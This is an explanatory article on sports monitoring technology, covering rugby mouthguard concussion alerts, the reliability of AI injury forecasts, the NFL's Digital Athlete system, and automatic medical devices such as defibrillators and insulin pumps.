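Starling acknowledged that people find it hard to "just trust the number" when a player seems all right. Yet in the same interview she warned against relying too much on the data to judge foul play, because a dangerous tackle may involve little force, just as a small knock can still concuss. Because a player may be concussed without triggering an alert, the matchday doctor can remove players who have had none. The doctor cannot overrule an alert, however, and any player who gets one must come off.

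World Rugby also identifies players who are outliers in their exposure to head accelerations, but leaves the response to their teams. Each team's medical and performance staff review the case, check for symptoms and inform the player. World Rugby requires no rest or other intervention, and selection is unaffected. Anyone with symptoms goes through the HIA as usual. Unlike the in-game alert, which is a mandatory trigger, the outlier report is decision support.

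### Why the limits are so high

Allan and colleagues, some of whom work for World Rugby, say the organisation chose the alert thresholds partly for what medical staff could handle and partly to limit disruption to the match. They say that with lower thresholds, players would leave the field so often that the HIA process could not cope, and players and coaches would eventually reject the mouthguards. Allan and colleagues call the chosen thresholds "sub-optimal" for finding concussions, but a necessary compromise.

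Their study shows how large the compromise is. It covered England's top men's and women's club competitions in 2022/23, before the alerts began. Getting players to wear the mouthguards was difficult, and only 250 of the 544 men and 132 of the 255 women who agreed to take part provided data. (At the 2025 Women's World Cup, every player wore one except two with braces, according to World Rugby's chief medical officer.) The researchers identified the players who had left the field for HIA1 in the ordinary way, found the impact responsible on video, and looked up the mouthguard's reading. They had 30 such removals involving 27 men, and eight among the women.

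On average, the impact that led to a man's removal measured 54.9 g, against 14.4 g for other impacts. In most of the statistical models for men, each additional g raised the odds of removal, by 5 to 12 per cent where the effect was significant. But 54.9 g is well below the alert threshold of 75 g, so many of these impacts would not have triggered an alert.

The researchers calculated what different limits would have caught. In the table, HIA1 removals are the cases to catch, and all other impacts are non-cases. The lower limits best balance catching the cases with excluding the non-cases.

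| Limit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Men, 24.3 g | 88.9% | 88.7% |
| Men, 75 g (in use) | 11.1% | 100% |
| Men, 1,960 rad/s² | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Men, 4,500 rad/s² (in use) | 40.7% | 99.5% |
| Women, 26.0 g | 100% | 94.5% |
| Women, 65 g (in use) | 25% | 99.8% |
| Women, 2,010 rad/s² | 100% | 92.8% |
| Women, 4,500 rad/s² (in use) | 12.5% | 99.7% |

The men's percentages appear to be shares of the 27 players, so 11.1 per cent is 3 men and 40.7 per cent is 11. Because an alert requires both limits to be met, at most those three men could have triggered one, and fewer if any of them fell short of 4,500 rad/s². By the same reasoning, at most one of the eight women could have triggered an alert.

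The numbers are so small that three of 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 29 per cent. The researchers' models also used the lowest readings for players with more than one removal, which may make the men's figures slightly too low.

Even the 24.3 g limit, which looks far better, would raise many false alarms because so many impacts occur in a match. Its specificity of 88.7 per cent means that more than one in ten ordinary impacts exceed it. The men's mouthguards recorded 38,842 head acceleration events over the season, so the limit would have produced roughly 4,400 false alarms to find fewer than 30 removals. The race doctor has the same problem because healthy runners outnumber ill ones, but the imbalance is much greater in rugby.

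Allan and colleagues make the same point about a single match, using earlier measurements from the men's game of about 2.8 events per player per hour above 2,000 rad/s². With 30 players on the field for 80 minutes, that comes to 112 alerts. If each led to a 12-minute HIA1, the assessments would take up more than 22 of the match's 40 player-hours.

At the current limits, alerts are rare enough to manage. Haughey and colleagues cite research suggesting one alert every 60 to 100 minutes in men's rugby and every 200 to 300 minutes in women's. If those are minutes of match time, that is about one alert a match in the men's game and one every three matches in the women's.

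Allan and colleagues defend the high limits by arguing that officials and doctors should spot many of the cases the mouthguard misses. That is reasonable for players who show signs, but it offers little to a concussed player who shows none and whose impact measured 60 g, because the mouthguard was the additional safeguard for that situation.

A better measure might ease the trade-off. In *Peak Power*, Tierney, Tucker and colleagues (2025) note that the current limits are based on how often such impacts occur in matches, not on a direct link to suspected or confirmed concussions. They propose measuring peak power, the highest rate at which the head's energy of motion changes during an impact. This combines straight-line and turning movement in one number.

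Peak power distinguished HIA1 removals from other impacts well in both sexes, but not clearly better than linear acceleration alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, peak power scored 0.961 in men and 0.923 in women, while linear acceleration scored 0.947 in both. At its best-balanced threshold, peak power had a specificity of 91.3 per cent in men, which would still produce far too many alerts. Tierney and colleagues do not propose using peak power as a threshold for removal without further testing.

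### Why 11.1 per cent is not the sensitivity for concussion

The study counted players who left for HIA1, and a player can go through HIA1 without being concussed, so the results don't show that the mouthguard misses almost nine in ten concussions. More importantly, those players had left because somebody noticed a sign or they reported a symptom. The mouthguard is meant to find players who show no signs and report no symptoms, and the study includes no removals of that kind because the alerts did not exist yet.

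The 11.1 per cent therefore estimates how often an alert would have confirmed what people had already noticed. The figure could be this low whether the device found many hidden concussions or hardly any.

Allan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the concussions diagnosed in elite men's rugby go unrecognised on the field. Reviewers who watched the video afterwards found that two-thirds of those players had shown signs or symptoms at the time, so better observation could in principle catch that group without a sensor. The remaining third, about 7 per cent of all diagnosed concussions, showed none even on review. Alerts could help with both groups, because they also draw attention to players whose signs everyone missed.

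To show whether alerts help, World Rugby would have to report how many players who came off only because of an alert were later diagnosed with concussion, and how many players with a late diagnosis had never had an alert. Allan and colleagues cannot answer either question because they measured removals from play, and they do not know whether players who took heavy impacts and stayed on developed symptoms after the match. Tierney and colleagues also measured removals.

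The data for this comparison should exist by now. World Rugby keeps a global database of HIA assessments, and even under the interim rule every player with an alert had to complete all three stages. The comparison is needed to show that the mouthguards have raised the number of concussions detected, because a rise in diagnoses could also come from more careful doctors or more honest players.

### Super League and Gareth O'Brien

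Super League clubs had used instrumented mouthguards since 2022, largely for research and for monitoring players after matches. Live alerts began with the first match of the 2026 season, using rugby union's thresholds. TotalRL (2026) reported that impacts that reach these thresholds occur less than once a match on average.

The medical standards of the Rugby Football League (RFL, 2026), the sport's governing body in England, list an alert as a "Criteria Two" sign, along with possible confusion and any head impact whose effect is not immediately clear. Medical staff must take a player with any of these signs off for a head injury assessment (HIA). The HIA lasts 15 minutes, and a player who passes cannot return sooner. It starts with five minutes' rest, during which the doctor can watch the replay. The player's doctor makes the final medical decision but cannot overrule a SCAT6 result below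 the player's baseline.

The alert appears on the team's own tablet, so the club's medical staff are largely responsible for enforcement on the day. A referee can stop play and ask for an examination, and in the men's competition a trained spotter watches for signs of concussion, but the doctor decides what to do about their concerns. The RFL can review the footage and ask a doctor to justify a decision, but only afterwards. An alert still makes the HIA mandatory, but unlike in union, the person who has to insist on it may work for the club that wants the player to stay on.

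A player who leaves for an HIA twice in the same match cannot return, whatever the second assessment shows. Two alerts can therefore end a player's match without anyone diagnosing a concussion. The standards allow for this and exempt such a player from the return-to-play programme for concussion.

Gareth O'Brien of Leigh Leopards has had two alerts in separate matches. The first came in a 22–16 home defeat by Catalans Dragons. According to TotalRL's *Leigh Leopards boss Adrian Lam voices concern over new mouthguards*, O'Brien insisted he had not been hit around the head, at first refused to come off, and helped to set up a try before he left. When a player refuses to leave, the RFL's rules allow medical staff to ask the referee to order him off, with the clock stopped until he goes. By the time O'Brien could return, only 40 seconds remained.

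O'Brien's second alert came just after the hour mark in an 18–14 defeat at Wakefield. *Leigh and Wakefield coaches weigh in on mouthguard HIA debate* (Olawumi, 2026) reports that he again had no symptoms and did not fail either assessment. Wakefield's Caleb Hamlin-Uele also appeared to come off because of an alert that night, and he too passed his assessment and returned.

Adrian Lam, Leigh's coach, said he supported the idea of the alerts but wanted a shorter process. He argued that the 15 minutes could become five if a review found nothing wrong with the player. He also asked whether the mouthguard might be faulty, because he had been told it went off again as O'Brien ran up the tunnel after the match. Daryl Powell, Wakefield's coach, was more concerned about substitutes. He said teams could cope with losing a forward from the middle of the field, but half-backs and outside backs were much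 harder to cover.

The second-hand report about the tunnel casts the most doubt on the device, because no tackle there could explain a reading above 75 g. The rest of the complaint is compatible with a working mouthguard. O'Brien said he had just been tackled hard, and a hard tackle to the body can accelerate the head. Passing the HIA doesn't make the alert false either, because the alert only indicated a heavy impact. But Leigh did lose an important player late in two close matches, and the assessments found no concussion.

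Lam's five-minute check would be hard to fit into the HIA. The first five minutes are the rest period, so the player would return just as the testing was due to start. The decision would depend on replay and visible symptoms, much as it did before the alerts. Union's interim rule had also let players without apparent problems keep playing, but it required the full HIA1 later in the match.

The RFL's chief medical officer, Dane Vishnubala, had made the medical case before the season. He said an impact of 65 or 75 g was significant, and that the RFL wanted to be certain players were properly assessed after one. This is a good reason to assess O'Brien even when he feels well, but it does not show that assessing a player without symptoms needs to take 15 minutes, which was Lam's point.

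The 2027 law changes leave the HIA protocols as they are, according to Love Rugby League's *Super League confirms 14 law changes including six-man interchange benches*, so Lam has not got his shorter check. Coaches will be able to name six substitutes instead of four, though they can still use only four. This may help with Powell's problem, since a club is more likely to have a spare half-back or full-back when the first choice goes off after an alert.

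## How far can injury and illness predictions be trusted?

The rugby mouthguard detects an impact that has already happened. Other monitoring systems are meant to predict injury or illness, and their warnings are much harder to trust. Staff can act at once on a sign of present danger, such as a very high body temperature, because they can check it on the spot, but they can't check a forecast that a player may tear a muscle next week until the week is over. The forecasts published so far may justify a conversation or an examination, but there is little evidence that resting players because of them prevents injuries.

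### Heat stroke now, a torn muscle next week

Doctors diagnose exertional heat stroke when an athlete's core temperature is above about 40 °C and the brain is not working normally, as when the athlete is confused or collapses. Medics prefer a rectal thermometer because ear, forehead and mouth readings are unreliable after hard exercise. The usual treatment is to put the athlete in cold water immediately.

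The capsule in the earlier road-race example measures temperature in the gut, and a cold drink can lower its reading if the runner swallowed the capsule only shortly before. Watches and skin patches usually estimate core temperature from signs such as skin temperature and heart rate, which adds another source of error. But a medic can resolve a doubtful reading within minutes by measuring again and asking the runner where she is. Cooling her needlessly also does far less harm than leaving heat stroke untreated.

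A monitoring system cannot measure a muscle injury before it happens, because the muscle is still intact. A player who has sprinted far more this week than in the previous month may be at greater risk, but the system can only estimate a probability. A player with a 20 per cent chance of injury will probably not get injured.

Illness warnings can be trusted only in part. If a player's resting heart rate jumps overnight, an infection may already be under way, but alcohol, heat or a bad night's sleep can have the same effect. Shanklin (2026), in *How your smartwatch and AI might detect early signs of illness*, writes that wearables are best at noticing changes from the body's usual patterns, which may be worth raising with a doctor. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate, but a doctor still has to make the diagnosis.

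### From sensor readings to a risk score

Forecasting systems use many of the same sensors as the mouthguard. *Building smarter surveillance*, an overview of monitoring in youth sport, describes units that combine an accelerometer and a gyroscope to record how athletes walk, jump and land, often with satellite positioning. Software turns these recordings into totals such as distance run and number of sprints. A watch or ring tracks heart rate and sleep, and some teams also take blood samples.

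The software then has to put these measurements on a common scale. Suppose a player's resting heart rate averages 52 beats a minute, with a standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread) of 3, and this morning it is 61. That is 9 beats, or three standard deviations, above the player's average. Doing the same calculation for sleep and sprint distance lets the software compare and combine all three measurements.

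To turn the results into a risk score, a machine-learning model needs past records of injured and uninjured players. It learns which combinations of results tended to come before an injury and gives each player a probability of injury. A person still chooses the probability at which a player's name turns red on the physiotherapist's screen. Consumer devices offer simpler scores. *Can Your Fitness Tracker Actually Predict an Injury?* (Zucker, 2026) describes "readiness" scores that companies derive from heart rate, activity and sleep and market as a way to predict injury.

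Good injury records are scarce, so some systems do without them. In *An unsupervised decision-support framework for multivariate biomarker analysis in athlete monitoring*, Rosito, Menezes and colleagues (2026) used eight measures from 22 male amateur footballers in Brazil, including resting heart rate, the stress hormone cortisol and creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. Five of the measures were taken before a match, straight after it and a day later, and the other three were taken once, giving 18 values per player. Software grouped players with similar values, and the researchers interpreted the groups, for example as showing muscle damage or metabolic stress.

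Grouping players this way gives staff more information than a red light does, because a player with damaged muscles may need different treatment from one who is short of energy. But without injury records, staff cannot use the groups to estimate how likely anyone in them is to get hurt. The finer of the two versions, which has five groups, would also average only about four players per group.

The method includes a safety check that sets aside any player whose combined values are more than 25 units from the group's average. If the average and standard deviation are calculated from the same 22 players, this check can never set anyone aside. In a group that small, no player can be more than about 4.6 standard deviations from the average on any measure, so the greatest possible distance across all 18 measures is about 19 units.

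Staff respond to a score in different ways. A physiotherapist may ask the player about soreness and test the strength of the leg, which lets staff find out whether the forecast makes sense. A coach may instead cut the sprints from a session, or assume the forecast is right and leave the player out altogether. *The next frontier of athletic intelligence in sports medicine and exercise science* warns that practitioners who treat such output as ground truth, without understanding its margins of error, may act on noise.

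### What 92.3 and 87.4 per cent measure

Some published accuracy figures make the forecasts look better than this. According to the news outlet Infobae, a review published in *Health Science Reports* in October 2026 screened 614 studies of wearable sensors and AI in sports medicine and included 28. The article highlights two results, neither of which measures how accurately a system predicts who will get injured next week: 92.3 per cent accuracy in a study of 50 athletes, and 87.4 per cent detection in a study of 87.

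The first study used motion sensors and electrodes that record muscle activity to classify situations as biomechanically risky or not. The researchers probably scored individual movements or stretches of recording rather than giving one verdict per athlete, since 46 correct verdicts out of 50 would be 92 per cent and 47 would be 94, and the reported figure lies between them. A system can be very good at recognising awkward landings without being able to predict which athletes will get hurt, because most awkward landings do no lasting harm.

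The second study is *Adaptive ensemble sizing with reinforcement learning for real-time ankle injury detection* (Alanazi, Alshehri and colleagues, 2026), whose figures match those in the article. Sensors on both ankles feed two neural networks, one that detects brief patterns such as impacts and one that detects slower changes such as fatigue. A third model predicts the ankle's movement 150 milliseconds ahead and gives it a risk score. The system counts scores above 0.6 as high risk, a fixed threshold the researchers chose because it best balanced missed events against false alarms. Another machine-learning component adjusts how much weight each network gets.

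The paper defines an "injury event" as a high-risk movement or biomechanical failure, confirmed on video, that immediately precedes or constitutes a sprain. There were 1,247 of these among the 87 athletes, or about 14 each. The recordings total roughly 48 hours if the windows run end to end, or one event every two to three minutes. Athletes don't sprain their ankles that often, so most of the events were presumably risky movements that didn't lead to a sprain.

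The paper defines its false-alarm rate of 12.1 per cent as the percentage of incorrect injury detections, which could mean the share of alarms that were wrong or the share of harmless moments that set off an alarm. The system assesses a new window of movement every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour, so under the second definition an athlete would get more than 4,000 false alarms an hour.

The other reading, that 12.1 per cent of alarms were wrong, is more favourable but still leaves a problem. The model's dataset had 15 harmless samples for every risky one, whereas the full recordings had nearly 1,400 windows for each event. At the same error rate for harmless samples, continuous use would produce nearly 300 false alarms an hour. A device could merge alarms that come close together, but a physiotherapist would still learn to ignore the device.

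The warning also comes too late for a doctor to approve an intervention or an athlete to veto one. The system predicted 76.3 per cent of events at least 150 milliseconds ahead, which is about as long as the body takes to react. Alanazi and colleagues suggest a vibration or sound that makes the muscles stiffen by reflex, a brace that tightens, or electrical stimulation of the muscle. Any of these would have to work automatically. They add that nobody has tested the system clinically or shown that it prevents injuries, so it isn't ready to guide medical decisions.

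Other studies use "risk" just as loosely. *Anthropometry and diagnostic aware deep learning for exercise assessment* (Reyes Leiva, Nikelova and Cerny, 2026) reports 97.8 per cent accuracy in predicting movement-related risk. Its participants were 15 healthy people who performed squats and deadlifts correctly and incorrectly, so the model was distinguishing good technique from bad. *A multimodal deep learning-based model for posture asymmetry recognition* promises injury-risk prediction for young table tennis players, but its 98.7 per cent figure is the chance that a player without a high-risk flag has no severe postural deviation, not the chance that the player will avoid injury.

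*Predictive accuracy of machine learning and markerless gait analysis for return-to-sport* pooled six studies that used wearable sensors to classify whether athletes were ready to return after a leg injury. The pooled accuracy was 92 per cent, and individual results ranged from 73 to 97 per cent. Classifying readiness is closer to a decision that staff make, but its accuracy does not measure whether athletes stay uninjured after they return.

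Even models built to predict injuries have a poor record. In 2022, Garrett Bullock and colleagues reviewed the existing models for muscle, bone and joint injuries in sport and could recommend none for use in practice. The models were poorly developed and at high risk of bias, which means that their methods were likely to make them look more accurate than they are. A common cause is too few injuries in the data. Rosito and colleagues note that widely cited studies of injury risk and workload often had fewer than 20 athletes, about one professional squad. A model with dozens of measurements and a handful of injuries will find some pattern that fits, even if that pattern doesn't predict injuries in another squad.

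Newer studies still have these problems. Most of the athletes in the *Health Science Reports* review were elite men, according to Infobae, and the studies differed too much for the reviewers to compare them directly. Alanazi and colleagues tested their model on 17 athletes who were not in its training data, which is better than testing it on the same people, but they say it still needs checking on separate datasets.

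### Twenty-five players, three flags a week

Suppose a club has a model that predicts injuries well. The squad has 25 players, each with a 3 per cent chance of injury in a given week. The model has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, so it flags four in five of the players who would get injured and one in ten of those who wouldn't.

In an average week, 0.75 players would get injured and the model flags 0.6 of them. It also flags 2.4 of the 24.25 who would have been fine. That makes three flags a week, and the share that are correct is

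0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 2.425) = 0.20, or about one in five.

Over a 40-week season, the model raises 121 flags, of which 24 are correct and 97 are false. It misses 6 of the 30 injuries.

Suppose the club rests every flagged player for a week and this always prevents the injury. It loses 121 player-weeks to prevent 24 injuries, or about five weeks per injury. If a typical injury keeps a player out for three weeks, the club saves only 72 player-weeks. To break even, the average injury would have to last about five weeks, or ten if rest prevents only half of the injuries. The club would also be without 12 per cent of its squad every week, and the flagged players might well be those who had played the most and whom the coach least wanted to lose.

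A ten-minute check for each flagged player would take about 20 hours over the season. That time is well spent if the checks catch even a few injuries, so a forecast that is a poor reason to rest a player can still be a good reason to examine one.

The result also depends heavily on what the model is meant to predict. *Emergency Clinical Decision for Sports Injury Management* cites a rate of 0.81 hamstring injuries per 1,000 hours in field-based team sports, where they make up about a tenth of all injuries. A player who trains and plays eight hours a week therefore has a weekly risk of roughly 0.65 per cent for a hamstring injury and 6.5 per cent for any injury. The table uses the same sensitivity and specificity throughout.

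| What the model predicts | Weekly risk per player | Flags per week in a squad of 25 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamstring injury | 0.65% | 2.6 | 5% |
| The example above | 3% | 3.0 | 20% |
| Any injury | 6.5% | 3.6 | 36% |

Warnings of a hamstring injury are right only one time in twenty, less often than warnings of any injury. But a correct hamstring warning is more useful, because the physiotherapist knows where to look.

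Real predictors may do worse than the one in this example. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* cites earlier research in which a measure of the load that pushes the knee inwards predicted tears of the anterior cruciate ligament in female athletes, with a sensitivity of 78 per cent and a specificity of 73 per cent. If 4 in 100 athletes tore the ligament, the test would flag about 29 of the 100, and about 3 of those 29 would have the injury. That might be enough to offer all 29 a strengthening programme, which would probably do the other 26 some good too, but it would be a very poor reason to keep all 29 out for a season.

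Better models could improve these numbers, though there may be a limit. *Predictive Utility of the Functional Movement Screen and Y-Balance Test*, a review of two common movement tests, reports that simple linear methods have not produced strong sensitivity or specificity. It adds that some researchers compare predicting injuries to forecasting a hurricane's path, because so many factors interact and change one another. More flexible machine-learning models may capture some of these interactions, but they cannot predict chance events such as an opponent landing on a player's ankle.

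### Why a rested player proves nothing

Once a club starts acting on the forecasts, it is hard to tell whether they are accurate. Suppose the model flags a winger on Thursday, the coach rests him, and he is fit on Monday. The rest may have prevented an injury, or he may have stayed fit without it. In the example above, four out of five flagged players would have stayed fit anyway.

A useless model would look just as good. If the club rested three players a week at random, none of those players would tear a muscle in a match either. Injuries in the squad would also fall by about 12 per cent, from 30 to 26 a season, because fewer people would be playing. With the good model and perfectly effective rest, they would fall to 6. The club can see the difference only among the players it did not rest, and only if it knows how many injuries to expect without a model. Injury totals vary so much from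 season to season that a modest benefit would be hard to spot.

Acting on the forecasts also distorts the data used to train the next version of the model. If the club prevents a winger's injury by acting on a forecast, its records show a heavy workload, a high risk score and no injury. A model trained on enough of these records may rate heavy workloads as safe and stop flagging them. The opposite error occurs when physiotherapists examine flagged players more closely and so find more minor strains in them, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

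One way around this is to run the model silently for a season. The software calculates the scores, nobody at the club sees them, and researchers later compare them with the injuries that occurred. Staff may feel uneasy about hiding a warning from a player, but until someone has shown that the warnings are worth acting on, hiding them doesn't deprive the player of anything known to help. A silent season tests whether the model can predict injuries, but not whether resting players prevents them.

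Testing whether responding to flags prevents injuries requires a trial that randomly assigns flagged players to get a response or not. Suppose one flagged player in five would get injured in a normal week, and lighter training would halve that. A trial would need about 200 flagged players in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One club, with its 121 flags a year, would take more than three seasons to reach that total, but four such clubs together could do it in one season.

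Torstein Dalen-Lorentsen and colleagues published a similar trial from Norway in 2021, though they randomised whole teams and used a simple formula instead of machine learning. The formula divides a player's recent training load by their average load over a longer period, so a high ratio indicates a sudden increase. The trial involved 482 elite youth footballers. Coaches in one group planned training to keep the ratio within set limits, while the other group trained as usual. Over the season, players in the two groups were about equally likely to report health problems.

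The trial shows why a plausible link between training load and injury is not enough to show that acting on it prevents injuries, though a better model, or a better response to it, might still work. *Machine Learning Applications for Wearable Sensor Data in Tennis and Padel*, a systematic review, also notes that predicting patterns related to injury does not show that a model can prevent injuries. It cites an earlier review of wearable sensors that found limited evidence connecting their measurements to actual injuries.

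### Did the Digital Athlete cut concussions by 17 per cent?

The boldest claim for injury prevention with AI concerns Digital Athlete, a system that American football's NFL built with Amazon Web Services. It creates a virtual version of every player from video, shoulder-pad sensors, training data and impact analysis. According to the business magazine Success, concussions fell by 17 per cent in 2024, to the lowest rate on record, "thanks to" this technology.

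Counting the head impacts in a single game used to take researchers four days, and computer vision now does such work in seconds. The analysis also showed that a quarterback under pressure tends to protect the ball instead of himself and is more likely to hit the back of his head, so manufacturers could put more padding there.

But the same article offers another explanation for the fall. The share of players in top-performing helmets rose from 40 to 99 per cent from one year to the next, though the article doesn't give the years. In 2024 the league also introduced a new kickoff, in which most players line up close together instead of running at each other from a distance, and allowed players to wear padded helmet covers in games. It banned the hip-drop tackle as well, although that tackle mainly injures legs.

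All of these applied across the league, so there were no teams without them to compare. Chance could also have contributed. The NFL records around 200 concussions a season, so a difference of about 10 per cent between two seasons would be unremarkable even if nothing had changed. A fall of 17 per cent suggests a real improvement, but it is too small to show how much each of the four or five possible causes contributed.

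The league could narrow down the cause by comparing the change in concussions on kickoffs with the change on other plays, or by comparing players in the same position who wore different helmets. If the helmets were responsible, the Digital Athlete would deserve some of the credit for their design. That would not be evidence that it can predict which player will get hurt, because a better helmet protects a player whether or not anyone predicted the hit.

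## Which medical devices already act without asking?

Injury forecasts are too uncertain for a machine to act on alone, but some devices already act on what they measure without a person approving each case. Implanted defibrillators shock the heart, insulin pumps change the dose every few minutes, and airbag vests inflate before the wearer hits the ground. They respond to events happening now or within the next half-hour, and each can do only one or two things. Software that settles a clinical question by itself is newer. In the United States, one such product has screened patients for diabetic eye disease since 2018. Utah is testing another that renews prescriptions, although doctors were still approving every renewal in August 2026.

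### Defibrillators that wait for a button

In many cardiac arrests, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. An electric shock can restore a working rhythm, and survival depends most on how soon it comes, according to *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator*. The defibrillators on the walls of stadiums and gyms read the heart's electrical activity through two sticky pads. Software compares the signal with set criteria to determine whether a shock could help.

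Defibrillators come in two designs with confusingly similar names. An "automated" defibrillator advises a shock but needs a person to deliver it, usually by pressing a button, while an "automatic" one delivers the shock itself. Other writers use the clearer names "semi-automatic" and "fully automatic". A fully automatic model tells everyone to stand clear and then delivers the shock. A rescuer who sees someone still touching the patient has to switch it off or disconnect the pads before it fires.

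A rescuer using a semi-automatic defibrillator can refuse a shock that the software advises, but the device won't deliver one that the software hasn't advised. The limits are reversed for rugby's matchday doctor, who can remove a player without an alert but can't keep a player on after one. The defibrillator's restriction makes sense for an untrained bystander, who can see that someone is touching the patient but can't read a heart trace.

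Removing the shock button from a defibrillator doesn't necessarily make it faster to use. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, 236 first-year medical students treated a mock cardiac arrest with either a push-button or an automatic model. Without any instruction, 226 of them delivered a shock. Students who had to press the button took 78 seconds on average, and those with the automatic model took 85. After a 15-minute lesson, the averages fell to 55 and 60 seconds. About 94 per cent of the students acted safely before the lesson and 97 per cent after it. The automatic model was probably slower because it has a built-in warning time that lets people stand clear.

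Even a few seconds matter, because rescuers have to stop chest compressions while the device analyses the heart rhythm and delivers the shock. International guidelines limit these pauses to 10 seconds, as Schäfer, Witwer and colleagues (2022) note in *Einfluss verschiedener automatisierter externer Defibrillatoren auf die Hands-off-Intervalle von Ersthelfern*. But researchers can't tell from a mock arrest how many bystanders would hesitate to press the shock button in a real one, and the risk of hesitation is the main argument for removing the button. The argument is stronger in a hospital room at night, where an automatic defibrillator with its pads already in place could shock a patient before a nurse arrived.

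The American Heart Association recommends that defibrillator software recognise more than 90 per cent of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the most treatable kind of quivering of the heart, and leave a normal rhythm alone more than 99 per cent of the time. These error rates cause fewer false alarms than they would in monitoring rugby players, because rescuers put the pads only on people who have already collapsed.

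### Implanted defibrillators in athletes

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin, usually with a wire into the heart, and times every heartbeat for years, though nearly all of them are harmless. If the rate stays above a programmed limit for a programmed time, the software checks whether the pattern looks dangerous. Many models first try a burst of rapid pacing, which can end some abnormal rhythms painlessly. If that fails, the device charges and gives a shock, typically within 10 to 20 seconds of the start of the abnormal rhythm.

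An implantable defibrillator shocks the heart without asking the patient, because she may be unconscious when she needs the shock. Her cardiologist sets the limits that trigger a shock in advance, and medical staff can suspend the shocks by holding a magnet over the device.

Those limits have a large effect on errors. Arthur Moss and colleagues compared three ways of programming ICDs in MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 heart patients published in 2012. With conventional settings, the device treated heart rates of 170 beats a minute or more after only a second or two. With one alternative, it treated only rates of 200 or more, and with the other, it waited up to a minute before treating the slower abnormal rhythms. Both alternatives cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by about three-quarters, and the risk of death was about half as high with the 200-beat limit as with the conventional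 settings. The patients were not athletes, but the result is relevant to athletes because hard exercise can push a healthy heart close to a low limit.

The best evidence on athletes comes from the ICD Sports Safety Registry. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Defibrillator Use in Sports* reports that the registry enrolled 440 people aged 10 to 60 who were already competing with an ICD. The most common diagnoses were long QT syndrome (20 per cent), hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (17 per cent) and arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy (13 per cent), all inherited heart conditions.

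*Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, a review of that condition in athletes, reports that over 44 months no ICD failed to stop a dangerous rhythm, and no athlete needed outside resuscitation, was injured because of a blackout or a shock, or died of a heart-rhythm problem during sport. *The safety of sports in children with inherited arrhythmia substrates* summarises a separate analysis of 129 participants aged 10 to 21, which also found no injuries or failed treatments over a median of 3.5 years.

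But shocks were common, and many were mistakes. In 2019, Hein Heidbuchel and colleagues compared 317 adult competitors from the registry with 80 people who trained hard for recreation.

| | Adult competitors | Recreational athletes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one appropriate shock | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| At least one inappropriate shock | 12% | 2.5% |

About three competitors received an unnecessary shock for every four who received a necessary one. An unnecessary shock is painful and frightening, and it can come in the middle of a match. The recreational athletes were older and more of them took beta-blockers, which slow the heart, so their lower rate of unnecessary shocks doesn't prove that competition causes them. Across the registry, athletes received more shocks during physical activity than at rest, but no more in competition or practice than in other exercise. Athletes who give up matches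 but keep running may therefore not avoid many shocks.

The wires can also fail. About 97 per cent of athletes were free of a probable or definite wire malfunction after five years and 93 per cent after ten. A damaged wire can pick up electrical noise, which the device may mistake for a dangerous rhythm.

Dimitri and Prutkin (2026), in *Athletes with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, call the registry data reassuring but not definitive. The athletes had already chosen to keep competing, and few were from sports where a moment's loss of control could be fatal. Even with no serious events among 440 people, the true risk over the study period could be as high as about 0.7 per cent. A climber or racing driver could receive a correct shock and still die in the fall or crash that followed.

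### Insulin pumps during exercise

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets most tissues take up glucose from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system uses an algorithm to control an insulin pump based on readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. It is a closed-loop device, meaning that it adjusts treatment from its own measurements without waiting for a person. The sensor takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, which is far too many for a person to approve the response to each.

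Control-IQ, the algorithm in an insulin pump from the American company Tandem, illustrates the loop. It uses recent glucose readings and insulin doses to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the forecast is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the pump reduces background insulin, and below 70 it stops delivering it. Above 160 it delivers more. Above 180 it can also add a correction dose, at most once an hour and at only 60 per cent of the dose it calculates. These thresholds are fixed, and the forecast comes from a mathematical model of the body, not from machine learning.

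Exercise makes the forecast less reliable, because working muscles take up more glucose from the blood and need less insulin to do it. The pump can stop delivering insulin at once, but it can't remove insulin already under the skin, which keeps working for hours. If a runner takes insulin for lunch at one o'clock and her glucose starts to fall soon after she sets off at two, the pump stops, but the lunchtime insulin keeps lowering her glucose. The sensor reads glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood, so her blood glucose may already be lower than the display shows.

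Automated insulin delivery systems still depend on users to count carbohydrates, announce meals and turn on any exercise setting in advance, according to *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026). On Control-IQ, that setting raises the glucose target and makes the pump stop delivering insulin at a forecast of 80 mg/dL instead of 70. In *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement from two diabetes societies, Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues (2024) recommend raising the target one to two hours before planned exercise and taking about a quarter to a third less insulin with a meal eaten shortly before it. Without advance notice of the exercise, the system may respond to a pre-run snack by giving extra insulin when the runner needs less.

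The Slovenian trial *Closed-loop glucose control in young people with type 1 diabetes* had 20 children and adolescents exercise in hospital without anyone entering the exercise into the algorithm. Each participant used the closed loop and an ordinary pump in separate sessions. Glucose was in the target range 84 per cent of the time with the closed loop and 69 per cent with the ordinary pump. Low blood sugar was equally rare with both, with a median of zero time below 59 mg/dL.

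In *Performance of Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm with Moderate Intensity Exercise*, adults each used the system for 54 hours and gave it 90 minutes' notice of exercise. The total of 648 patient-hours implies 12 participants. Eight of them had a total of 13 episodes of glucose below 70 mg/dL, and the participants needed sugar 15 times. None of the episodes occurred overnight, which is encouraging because exercise can lower glucose for many hours. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many episodes the algorithm prevented.

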